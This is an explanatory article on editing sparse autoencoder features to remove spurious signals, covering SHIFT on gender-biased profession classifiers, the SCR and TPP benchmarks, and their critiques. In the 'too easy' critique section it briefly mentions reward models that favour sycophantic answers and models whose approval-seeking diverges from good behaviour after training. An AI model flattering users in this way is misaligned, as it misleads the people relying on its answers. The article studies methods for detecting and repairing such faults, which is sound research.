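# Repairing model failures by editing features whose meaning humans have not verified

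## What it means to edit a feature, and when its meaning is verified

A neural network computes its answers using long lists of internal numbers, which researchers can change while the network runs, sometimes to repair a fault. If a network relies on information it should ignore, an engineer can search for the internal features that carry that information and switch them off without retraining the network. Researchers disagree about how much anyone must know about those features first, particularly whether a person must confirm what they represent.

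One example is a classifier that reads short biographies to decide whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and the classifier came to rely mostly on gender. An algorithm ranks the network's internal features by how much each contributes to the classifier's decision, and selects the top fifty as candidates for switching off. Nobody has examined these fifty features. Some may respond to "she" and "her", but others may respond to hospital vocabulary, which the classifier needs, or to something people have no word for.

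The case combines two experiments. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built the gender-reliant classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and inspected the candidate features by hand. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the selection of features and reported results for the top fifty in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The Gemma classifiers had mostly learned to detect profession, so the researchers instead removed profession to improve the recognition of gender. Both models are small by the standards of 2026.

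### The fault: a signal that accompanies the right one

The classifier should use profession, the intended signal, rather than gender, a spurious signal that correlates with profession in the training data. Marks and colleagues drew two samples from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on gender fits its labels as well as a rule based on profession. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so the two rules disagree on the male nurses and female professors.

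Average accuracy is a poor measure of this fault. A classifier that used only gender would still get half of the balanced set right, while misclassifying every male nurse and every female professor. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, which is zero for this classifier.

The two signals, profession and gender, agree on half of the balanced set and conflict on the other half, where any answer matches exactly one of them. A classifier's accuracies on profession and gender can therefore add up to at most 150%. The classifier that Marks and colleagues started from scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender. These scores add up to nearly the maximum, and they imply that its answers matched gender in about three-quarters of the conflicting cases. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%.

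The classifier is a probe, a small linear model that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger language model, whose weights stay fixed. For each biography, Marks and colleagues averaged the numbers from the next-to-last layer over all the words. The probe multiplied each average by a weight and added the products, and the resulting score determined the predicted profession.

### Activations, neurons and features

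Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one list of activations per token at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, each list has 2,304 entries. One entry is a neuron. A direction is a more general concept, a fixed pattern across the entries, such as entry 5 going up while entry 90 goes down by half as much. Here, a feature is any neuron or direction that researchers treat as one item and can measure or edit.

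Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for just one thing. If they did, they would be the obvious thing to edit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names in one text and for date formats, program code or people's names in others. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Switching it off to remove one of its meanings disturbs the others.

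The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which describes experiments on very small networks with synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When features occurred rarely, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes little interference if two features seldom appear in the same input, but it means that one neuron helps represent several unrelated things. It is still not settled whether large language models work this way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

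A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate what the neurons mix. It rewrites an activation list x as a sum:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₙ(x)·vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, and each f(x) is a coefficient that measures how strongly that direction is present in the input. The term b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. A direction together with its coefficient is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than x has entries. Marks and colleagues used 64 latents per entry, while Karvonen and colleagues used eight in their own Gemma dictionaries, or about 18,400 in all. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the coefficients. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so only a few latents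 are active at once. In the model's main stream of activations, the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues had between 54 and 108 active latents on average, depending on the layer.

People find latents easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score the interpretability of both on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random latents averaged 52.8, and the latents that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 81.5. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a wider public would probably have agreed less.

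Editing latents leaves the error term ε(x) unchanged, so any gender information in it stays in the network. This term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations that Marks and colleagues studied. The dictionary can also change between training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. A label therefore applies to a latent in one dictionary, and that latent may have no counterpart in another.

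### Three kinds of edit

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or else to its average over some body of data. Clamping holds the activation at a value that the researcher chooses. Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs, whatever the feature's activation happens to be. For a latent with direction v, each edit amounts to adding some multiple of v to the activation list:

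- ablation to zero adds −f(x)·v
- clamping at a value c adds (c − f(x))·v
- steering adds α·v, where α is a strength that the researcher sets

Ablating a feature to zero is the same as clamping it with c = 0. Steering does not require an autoencoder. A common method is to subtract the average activations on texts that show an unwanted behaviour from the average on texts that show the wanted one, and use the difference as the steering direction.

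Suppose that the profession classifier answers "nurse" when its score is positive and "professor" when it is negative, and that a latent has an activation of 3 on some biography. Each unit of activation changes the score by the dot product of the latent's direction and the probe's weights, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the dot product is 0.5, the latent adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the score, and ablating it to zero removes that 1.5. If everything else in the biography contributes −0.4, ablation lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.4 and changes the answer from "nurse" to "professor". Clamping the latent at 1 instead would reduce its contribution to 0.5 and the score to 0.1, so the answer would remain "nurse".

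Steering with α = −2 also lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.1. But it lowers the score of every other biography by 1.0 too, including those where the latent was inactive and ablation would have changed nothing.

The calculation is exact only because the probe reads the autoencoder's output directly, as it did in Karvonen and colleagues' setup. Switching off fifty latents then subtracts fifty such products. If the latent is in an earlier layer, the layers in between transform its contribution, and researchers have to estimate the effect or rerun the model with the edit. The size of the effect doesn't depend on whether anyone knows what the latent represents in either case. The numbers 3 and 0.5 would be the same whether the latent responds to "she" or to "ward".

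### Four states of knowledge about a feature

Before switching off a latent, a researcher may have no label for it, a machine-written label, a label that a person has checked, or a measurement of its causal effect. A researcher can have that measurement without any label, so these are not successive stages.

Training an autoencoder produces directions and coefficients, but no descriptions of what they mean. An unlabeled latent therefore has only an identifier, such as "attn_3/22029" in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which gives its place in the network and a number.

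A machine-written label usually comes from a language model that reads the passages on which the latent is most active and proposes what they have in common. An LLM judge has the narrower task of rating how closely a latent relates to a given concept. Karvonen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For each latent, they gave it five passages and the five tokens that the latent most promotes, and it returned scores from 0 to 4. They adjusted its instructions using 60 examples that they had labelled by hand. Agreement between the judge and the human raters was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers called this reasonable, but it leaves room for many mistakes on individual latents.

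A label is verified when a person has checked it against evidence about the feature. In the biography experiment, latent attn_3/22029 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so Marks and colleagues switched it off. They kept another latent that was active on "RN" and "nurse". In both cases they wrote that the feature "probably" served the signal in question, and this kind of inspection can support about that much confidence.

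The person can also be wrong. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and missed that it responded to grammar, such as plural nouns. Other errors come from the dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that appears to detect words starting with "s" but does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. A person who reads only the passages that activate the first latent will not see this gap.

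Researchers measure a feature's causal effect by running the model with and without the edit and comparing the behaviour. An attribution score estimates the same effect with less compute; in the experiments of Marks and colleagues, the estimates were mostly close to the exact effects, with exceptions in the earliest layers. For a more demanding assessment than a single number, Barez and colleagues list three tests: whether the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the feature (necessity), whether the feature produces the behaviour on its own (sufficiency), and whether the effect is confined to that behaviour (specificity). A feature may be necessary for one behaviour and also affect others.

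A feature's effect can be measured without labelling the feature. For comparison with their own method, Marks and colleagues also switched off the 55 features with the largest causal role in the classifier's recognition of gender on the balanced set, and no human judgement was involved in choosing them. Conversely, a feature may have a carefully checked label, such as "nursing", but a dot product with the probe so close to zero that editing it would change no answers.

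Researchers can also label features after choosing them. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that grew out of the work on automated selection, uses a probe to choose latents and reports that both people and an LLM judge then found them interpretable and well matched to the target concepts. This is encouraging for automated selection, at least for concepts that people had named in advance, but it is less informative about features that nobody has words for. Barez and colleagues define a concept inside a network as something that need not have a natural human description, although they reserve the word "feature" for representations that people can interpret, a narrower usage than the one here. Their evaluation framework also scores causal validity separately from human interpretability. If a feature has no human description, researchers may be unable to verify a label for it, however well they have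 measured its effect.

### Four views on what a repair needs

Researchers disagree about what they need to know about a feature before editing it to repair a model. Some think a person must judge each feature, because only a person can decide whether its information belongs to the task. Others think a measured effect is enough, so an algorithm may edit whichever features drive the unwanted behaviour, whether or not they have been labelled. A third group accepts machine-written labels, since people cannot inspect thousands of features and a language model can. A fourth would use features to locate the fault but repair it by other means, such as new training data or a method trained for a target that researchers have already identified.

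## The view that a person must judge each feature

The case for human judgement starts with training data that cannot determine which of two signals a classifier should use. In the ambiguous set, gender predicts profession perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not help. Most earlier methods for removing a spurious signal cannot work from this set alone, because they need extra labelled examples in which the two signals disagree. With some examples of male nurses, an engineer can give them more weight in training, train the classifier to do well on its worst group, or find the directions that carry gender and erase them.

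Marks and colleagues argue that the root of the problem is that the classifier uses a signal nobody intended it to use, rather than a lack of examples. In their account, such a signal is wrong however well it predicts the labels. Gender would still be the wrong basis for the decision if every nurse in the country were a woman. A person who can read the feature can decide whether it belongs to the task without further labels, because that depends on what people want from the classifier. In a talk in April 2025, Marks and colleagues said that a model "must achieve right answers for the right reasons" in order to generalise.

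They mention two situations in which the missing examples might be hard to get. In the first, the classes come from different sources. If most X-rays of pneumonia came from one hospital and most healthy ones from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. In the second, developers may train a language model on human approval using tasks people can check, then use it on harder tasks they can't. Approval and good behaviour match throughout training and may differ only afterwards, when nobody can easily label the examples where they differ.

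### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues call their method Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT. It begins with a search for the features that drive the classifier's answers. For a biography x with the correct profession y, the classifier C gives that profession a probability C(y | x), and its loss is −log C(y | x). The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows as the probability falls. The effect of a feature with activation a is the change in the loss when a becomes zero:

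effect = loss(x, with a set to 0) − loss(x)

Suppose the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a nurse's biography, and ablating one latent lowers this to 0.6. The loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so the latent's effect on that biography is about 0.4.

The researchers estimate these effects with attribution scores. They compute the slope of the loss with respect to the activation at ten evenly spaced points between a and zero, average the slopes, and multiply the average by the change in activation, −a. They then sum each latent's effects over all the words in a biography, average the sums over many biographies, and keep the latents whose average exceeds a threshold. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.

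The search uses only the ambiguous set, in which "she" and "ward" both help the classifier recognise a nurse. Gender latents and profession latents can both score highly, so the score does not separate them.

In the second step, a person judges each feature. Marks and colleagues inspected the features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which each feature is most active and the words it makes more likely. The passages come from a large general collection of text, so they needed no new biographies or labels. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features to be irrelevant to profession. Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names.

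Marks and colleagues could not interpret some Gemma latents, which were active mainly on the marker that opens every text and promoted uninformative words. They excluded these latents from the inspection and did not ablate them, although the latents could have large effects on the model's output. Leaving uninterpretable features in place protects the intended signal, but it would equally protect a spurious signal that people cannot describe.

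In the third step, the researchers ablate the rejected features. In an optional fourth step, they retrain the probe on the ambiguous set while those features stay off. Although this data caused the original problem, profession is now the main thing left in the activations that predicts the labels, because most of the gender information is gone.

### The results on the biographies

Marks and colleagues measured all accuracies on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% on gender. The "oracle" is a probe they trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels, so its accuracy shows roughly how well a probe can do.

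| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
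| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, ablation produced most of the improvement. Switching off the 55 features raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining then raised these to 93.1% and 89.0%, close to the oracle.

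On Gemma, ablation removed the reliance on gender but damaged the classifier. The damage is easiest to see by splitting the balanced set into the half where gender and profession agree and the half where they conflict. The accuracy on each half follows from the table:

- profession accuracy where the signals agree = profession + gender − 50
- profession accuracy where they conflict = profession − gender + 50

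The original Gemma classifier was right in 99.6% of cases where the signals agreed and 35.8% of cases where they conflicted. After the ablation, it was right in 77.5% and 74.5%, respectively. Its accuracy no longer depended much on whether the signals agreed, but it now misclassified some biographies that it had previously classified correctly.

The reason seems to be that the classifier had begun to favour one profession for both men and women. The worst-group accuracy of 50.0% must belong to one of the two conflicting groups, because otherwise another group would have to exceed 100%. The other conflicting group must then have been at about 99%. This bias could arise if the ablated features had been pushing the score in one direction on most biographies, because the probe's weights were trained with those contributions present. Retraining can correct such an imbalance, and it raised the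 accuracies on the two halves to 97.4% and 92.6%.

The retraining result is probably the best evidence for SHIFT. Gender still predicted the training labels perfectly, so a new probe could have used any gender information that was still easy to read from the activations. Its gender accuracy was only 52%, which suggests that the person inspecting the features had missed little that the probe could use.

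### How much the person contributed

The table also includes comparisons that help separate the value of the human judgement from the value of the features. When Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen latents, almost nothing changed. This rules out the possibility that any ablation of that size would help, but the control is lenient because each dictionary has thousands of latents and perhaps a hundred are active at once, so a few dozen random ones will mostly have been inactive. Choosing randomly among the 67 features that the search had found would have been a harder test of the inspection.

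The "feature skyline", the automatic choice of 55 features mentioned earlier, comes closer to that. It draws on the same 67 features but uses the gender labels of the balanced set, which SHIFT does not. On Pythia it gave the same profession accuracy as the hand-picked features, 88.5%, but a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% instead of 76.0%. Marks and colleagues concluded that SHIFT picks the best features to remove, or nearly the best.

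That conclusion warrants caution. Both selections remove 55 of the same 67 features, so they share at least 43 and can differ only in which twelve they keep. On Gemma, both remove 43 of 46, so they can differ in at most three of the features they remove. The skyline did better there, by 4.8 points on profession and 6.7 points on the worst group.

The 62.9% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. If the four groups are equal in size, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average of 84.2% for the two conflicting groups. Neither of them could then be below 68.4%, since the other can't exceed 100%, and both agreeing groups would have to be higher than that. The worst-group figure may come from a different sample or run. The hand-picked features would still do better on Pythia, though perhaps by less than the published gap.

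Overall, people did about as well as a ranking that used labels they didn't have. That matters when the labels don't exist, the situation SHIFT was meant for, but when they do, these results give little reason to prefer a person to the ranking. Marks and colleagues did not report a retrained version of the skyline, so it isn't clear whether the remaining differences would have persisted after the fourth step.

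Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up. They show two of the neurons that mattered most to the classifier. One seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences containing capital letters or numbers. The other had positive activations on words starting with a capital and negative activations on many other words, with no theme they could identify. A person looking at these neurons has no basis for deciding whether the classifier uses them to detect gender or profession.

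The researchers therefore used the gender labels of the balanced set to choose the neurons, and held those neurons at their average activation. For Pythia, this "neuron skyline" reached 75.5% accuracy on profession and 41.5% on the worst group. For Gemma, worst-group accuracy fell to 5.6%, below the 18.2% of the unedited classifier. The neurons that contributed most to recognising gender also helped recognise profession, so removing them hurt both. Editing neurons thus failed even when nobody had to interpret them. The comparison is good evidence for editing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, but weaker evidence about who should choose the latents.

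In concept bottleneck probing, a person decides what belongs to the task once, by choosing a list of words, and does not inspect any features. Marks and colleagues chose twenty words related to the task, including "nurse", "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". For each biography, they measured how similar the model's activations were to its activations on each of these words, and trained a probe on the twenty similarities alone. On Gemma, the probe scored 90.2% on profession and 86.7% on the worst group, much better than SHIFT without retraining and somewhat worse than SHIFT with it.

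In principle, SHIFT has an advantage over such a list. Marks and colleagues say it can remove an unintended signal that nobody knew about beforehand, because the inspector might notice it among the features. The biography experiment cannot confirm this, because the people inspecting the features had built the gender correlation into the data. A better test would use inspectors who knew only the intended task, and would measure how often they agree, since Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and tasks.

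### The objection that the task is too easy

In 2025, other researchers reran the Pythia experiment and objected that it was too simple to show SHIFT was useful. Gender in these biographies comes largely from individual words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". A feature that detects one of those words is enough to remove it, whatever else the autoencoder has learned.

Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the embedding layer, which represents each token without its context. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Those 45 came from later layers and could in principle represent something more abstract than a word, but ablating them contributed less to worst-group accuracy than ablating the ten embedding features, which detect individual words.

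The critics then tried a method that used no features. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. It scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

This result depends on the probe's layer. Deleting the words gave 93.7% with a probe on layer 1, but SHIFT used a probe on layer 4. With the probe on layer 4, deleting the words gave 86.5%, below SHIFT's 93.1%. Layer 4 may contain traces of gender that the deleted words do not account for, or the deletions may disturb the model's later computations. Someone who only wanted a good classifier would choose layer 1.

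With a different model, the critics needed only the embedding layer. After they removed the gendered words from the training data, a probe on the averaged embeddings scored 92.7%. A probe trained on unbiased data scored 89%, although the critics noted that this ordering held for one particular random seed.

The critics blame the dataset rather than SHIFT, and think any similarly simple dataset would be just as uninformative. That seems right. Their objection also leaves the argument for human judgement mostly intact, because someone still had to decide that "she" and "Mr" were irrelevant to profession before deleting them. But the results do undermine the claim that a person must make this decision by inspecting internal features, since a short list of words was enough on this task.

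A convincing test would need a spurious signal that deleting a list of words cannot remove. The critics suggested using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to repair a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. A reward model might favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy has no fixed vocabulary, and an answer can be both flattering and correct, so deleting words would not separate flattery from correctness. The critics also wanted SHIFT to outperform simpler methods by enough to justify training autoencoders. They knew of no study that had separated concepts of this kind, though some follow-up work had used more complex datasets than the biographies.

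### Later tests

Much of the later work has used SHIFT's experiment to evaluate autoencoders, usually replacing the person with an automatic selection rule. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way to train autoencoders and tests them on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with a benchmark adapted from SHIFT, which it illustrates with profession and gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reuses the biographies to test autoencoders specialised in rare concepts, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for general-purpose autoencoders.

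That gain is hard to interpret because either the new dictionary or the new selection rule could account for it. The figures for the general-purpose autoencoders are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained by selecting features by hand, while the specialised autoencoders used the skyline's ranking. The number of ablated features, from 1 to 200, was chosen to give the best profession accuracy on a development set.

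Mueller, who helped develop SHIFT, took on a harder task with Shan in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025). They wanted to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, without making it worse at recognising demographic information, such as the group that a name suggests. Deleting every word that indicates gender or race would fail this test, because the model has to keep using those words. Ablating latents chosen by attribution score reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the recognition of names. For stereotypes about education, latents chosen by their correlation with the demographic group worked better. The result is encouraging for feature editing beyond the biographies, but Shan and Mueller chose the latents by numerical rules, so it does not show what a person's judgement would add.

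In a more direct follow-up, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared SHIFT with a faster search of their own on the biographies. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining reached 72.8% accuracy on profession and 43.7% on the worst group, even lower than Marks and colleagues had found. On Gemma-2-9B, it reached 77.1% and 67.9%. Retraining again accounted for most of the improvement, raising profession accuracy to 94.2% on the smaller model and 96.0% on the larger one.

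Concept bottleneck probing nearly closed its gap with retrained SHIFT on the larger model. It scored 94.7% on profession, slightly below SHIFT, and 91.5% on the worst group, slightly above SHIFT's 90.3%. As models get larger, inspecting features may therefore offer little over listing relevant words, at least when the task is as simple as this one.

The faster search replaces SHIFT's effect estimates with a regression that predicts the classifier's target from a single layer's latents and pushes most of their weights to zero. Yin and colleagues still picked out the gender features by hand. With retraining, their method scored 95.1% on Gemma-2-2B and 96.9% on Gemma-2-9B, both slightly above SHIFT.

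Their figures are also relevant to whether human inspection remains practical for larger models. SHIFT selected 49 features in Pythia-70M, 65 in Gemma-2-2B and 71 in Gemma-2-9B, so the number grew by less than 50% while model size grew more than a hundredfold. A person can read 71 features in an afternoon. But the spurious signal was gender in every case, and a subtler one might be spread over many more features. The published running times, 908 seconds for SHIFT on the largest model and 107 for the faster search, exclude the time people spent interpreting features.

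## The view that a measured effect is enough

If an edit makes a model behave better on data not used to choose the edit, the repair has worked, whatever the edited features represent. Developers already judge most changes to a model this way. They don't ask what each changed weight means after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), for example.

Another argument for this view is that requiring labels limits repairs to faults that people can put into words. Marks and colleagues left some influential Gemma latents switched on because they could not interpret them. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that because developers generally don't know in advance what form a spurious correlation will take, an effective intervention should not depend on labels for it.

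The drawback is that someone must be able to measure the improvement. Accuracy on the ambiguous set, the only labelled data that SHIFT uses, cannot show it. Methods that rely on measured effects therefore need an addition such as a balanced set, labels for the spurious signal, or a grader that can recognise the unwanted behaviour.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic procedure called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They built it to compare autoencoders and said they were not trying to improve on existing methods for erasing concepts. But SCR carries out a complete repair, and it can do so without anyone interpreting a feature.

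It selects latents by an attribution score. For a latent with direction d and a probe with weights P that detects some concept, the score is:

I = (d · P) × (average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it)

Suppose the probe detects whether a biography describes a woman. One latent has a dot product of 0.5 with the probe's weights, and its activation averages 3.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men, so its score is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. A second latent has a larger dot product of 0.8 but averages 2.0 on women and 1.9 on men, so its score is only 0.08. Ablating this second latent would move the probe's output by about 1.6 on a typical biography, but by nearly the same amount for both genders. Subtracting the averages filters out latents like this, which are active on most texts regardless of gender.

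When other layers lie between the latent and the output, researchers replace the dot product with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the latent's activation changes. The score is then an estimate, which is less accurate if the gradient varies a lot between the original and edited activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the latents to ablate. The first follows SHIFT by taking the latents with the largest absolute scores for the biased classifier and having an LLM judge select those that seem unrelated to the intended concept. The second trains a separate probe to predict the spurious signal and takes the latents with the largest absolute scores for that probe, without using a judge. This is the same idea as the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, and it needs gender labels, which SHIFT does not.

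The procedure then sets the selected latents to zero, measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set and converts it to a score:

S = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which later applied SCR, explains that a score of 0 means the ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy and 1 means it recovered all of it. SHIFT's profession accuracies on Pythia-70M give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.30, and the feature skyline scores 0.48. A negative score means the edit made the classifier worse, as the neuron skyline did on Gemma, where it scored about −0.10.

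The SCR score makes different models and datasets comparable, but it uses average accuracy. An average of 88.5% across four groups of equal size could mean 100% on three groups and 54% on the fourth, so anyone using SCR to approve a repair would also want the worst-group accuracy.

The automatic procedure worked well as a repair on the biographies. With Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on professors and nurses from 59% to 90% using a single autoencoder on one layer. SHIFT's arrangement, with autoencoders throughout the network, reached 88%. The single autoencoder was a TopK model, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token. In the best result on a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, profession accuracy rose from 63% to 88% and gender accuracy fell from 86% to 53%.

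These results come from favourable conditions. The figures for architects and journalists are the best that any of the autoencoders achieved. The researchers also adjusted the fault. When they trained the Gemma probe in large batches, it hardly used gender, with an accuracy below 55%, so they reduced the batch size until it used both signals. They kept only pairs of classes on which the biased classifier reached at least 60% for both signals. They had no principled way to decide how many latents to ablate, so they increased the number until differences between autoencoders became statistically significant, and found that larger models needed more. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but someone repairing a deployed classifier cannot adjust the fault to suit the method.

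The benchmark uses the classifier's starting accuracies to determine which signal counts as spurious. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), it ablates gender latents if the classifier starts out less accurate on profession than on gender, and profession latents otherwise. This method is harmless for testing an autoencoder, but to repair a classifier, someone has to decide which signal it should use.

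### Measuring whether the effect is confined

SCR works only on datasets with two signals that can be made to coincide. Karvonen and colleagues therefore devised a second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which works on any collection of texts sorted into several classes. It trains one probe per class, selects the latents that contribute most to one of the probes, ablates them, and measures every probe's accuracy again.

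For example, suppose ablating the latents selected for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the professor probe's by 2. The gap is 23 points, or 0.23. The score combines these gaps over all the classes, so it is high when ablating each set of latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe and mostly spares the others. An edit that damaged the activations indiscriminately would lower the accuracy of every probe and score close to zero.

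SCR selects latents by the absolute value of their scores, because a gender signal can push a classifier in either direction. TPP uses the signed scores, since only latents that push towards the class are relevant to it.

TPP supports the view that a measured effect is enough by providing evidence that an edit leaves other things alone, which accuracy on one task cannot provide. But the evidence only covers the classes in the dataset. A set of "nurse" latents might score well on professions even if editing them also affects the model's grammar or its knowledge of medicine, which none of the probes measure.

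### Scores with and without a judge

Karvonen and colleagues computed both scores with and without the LLM judge's filter. Across autoencoders, the two versions correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. They recommended skipping the judge when speed matters, since the computation then takes seconds, and using it when researchers want more confidence that the latents are interpretable.

Each data point in these correlations is an autoencoder. A high correlation means that autoencoders which do well without the filter also tend to do well with it, so the unfiltered score, which takes less work to obtain, is a fair substitute for ranking them. The filter can still change how much a repair helps. If three autoencoders scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 without the filter and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with it, the correlation would be perfect even though the filter halved the benefit of every repair.

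The correlations also leave room for exceptions. A correlation of 0.81 accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the scores, and one of 0.88 for about three-quarters. Including very poor autoencoders in the sample would raise both figures without making the two versions agree any better on the good ones. In TPP, the two versions clearly disagreed on an untrained autoencoder, which scored relatively well without the judge. The judge was also a language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, so the comparison can't establish that human inspection would be redundant.

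A developer deciding whether to skip inspection would need a different experiment that compares the filtered and unfiltered edits on the same model for each group and examines the latents on which the two edits differ.

### The scores in use since 2025

SCR and TPP became part of SAEBench, which researchers now routinely use to argue that a new kind of autoencoder is better than an old one. The gains can be small. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders and ablated the 20 latents most associated with gender in Pythia-70M. Their most successful method, in which each autoencoder learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, scored 0.066 on SCR for professors and nurses, compared with 0.047 for a single autoencoder with the same total number of latents.

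If the classifier had the same starting and oracle accuracies as the one in SHIFT, a score of 0.066 would mean that accuracy improved by about two percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The ensemble did better on all four pairs of professions, so its advantage may well be real, but neither method came close to repairing the classifier.

Gadgil and colleagues' less successful method averaged eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and scored 0.021. They suggest that such an ensemble contains many near-copies of the same gender latents, so ablating 20 of them still leaves the classifier enough to predict gender. This is a practical problem for any rule that edits a fixed number of top-ranked features, because the number needed depends on how many latents share the signal.

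*Aligned Training* reports larger differences in some settings. Its method ties the direction an autoencoder uses to detect a feature to the direction it uses to write the feature back. On Pythia-160M, this improved SCR scores at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly higher with up to about 110 latents active at once, and the new method scored higher above that.

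How much such comparisons mean is now in dispute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma autoencoder, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs of SCR was reliable only if it was at least 0.031 with ten ablated latents, or 0.086 with 500. For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

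Chanin also tracked the scores during autoencoder training. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With ten latents, SCR fell for two of the four autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues had found that both scores rose on average during training and had treated this as a check on their validity. Chanin also tested SCR on artificial activations built from known features and found that it became negatively correlated with an autoencoder's true quality when he ablated many latents. He concludes that researchers should not use either score to evaluate autoencoders.

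This is a serious problem for ranking autoencoders but a smaller one for the view that a measured effect is enough, because a classifier that improves on held-out data has improved even if the edit relied on a poor autoencoder. The audit does undermine the further inference that a high score means the procedure found clean gender features.

### Image models

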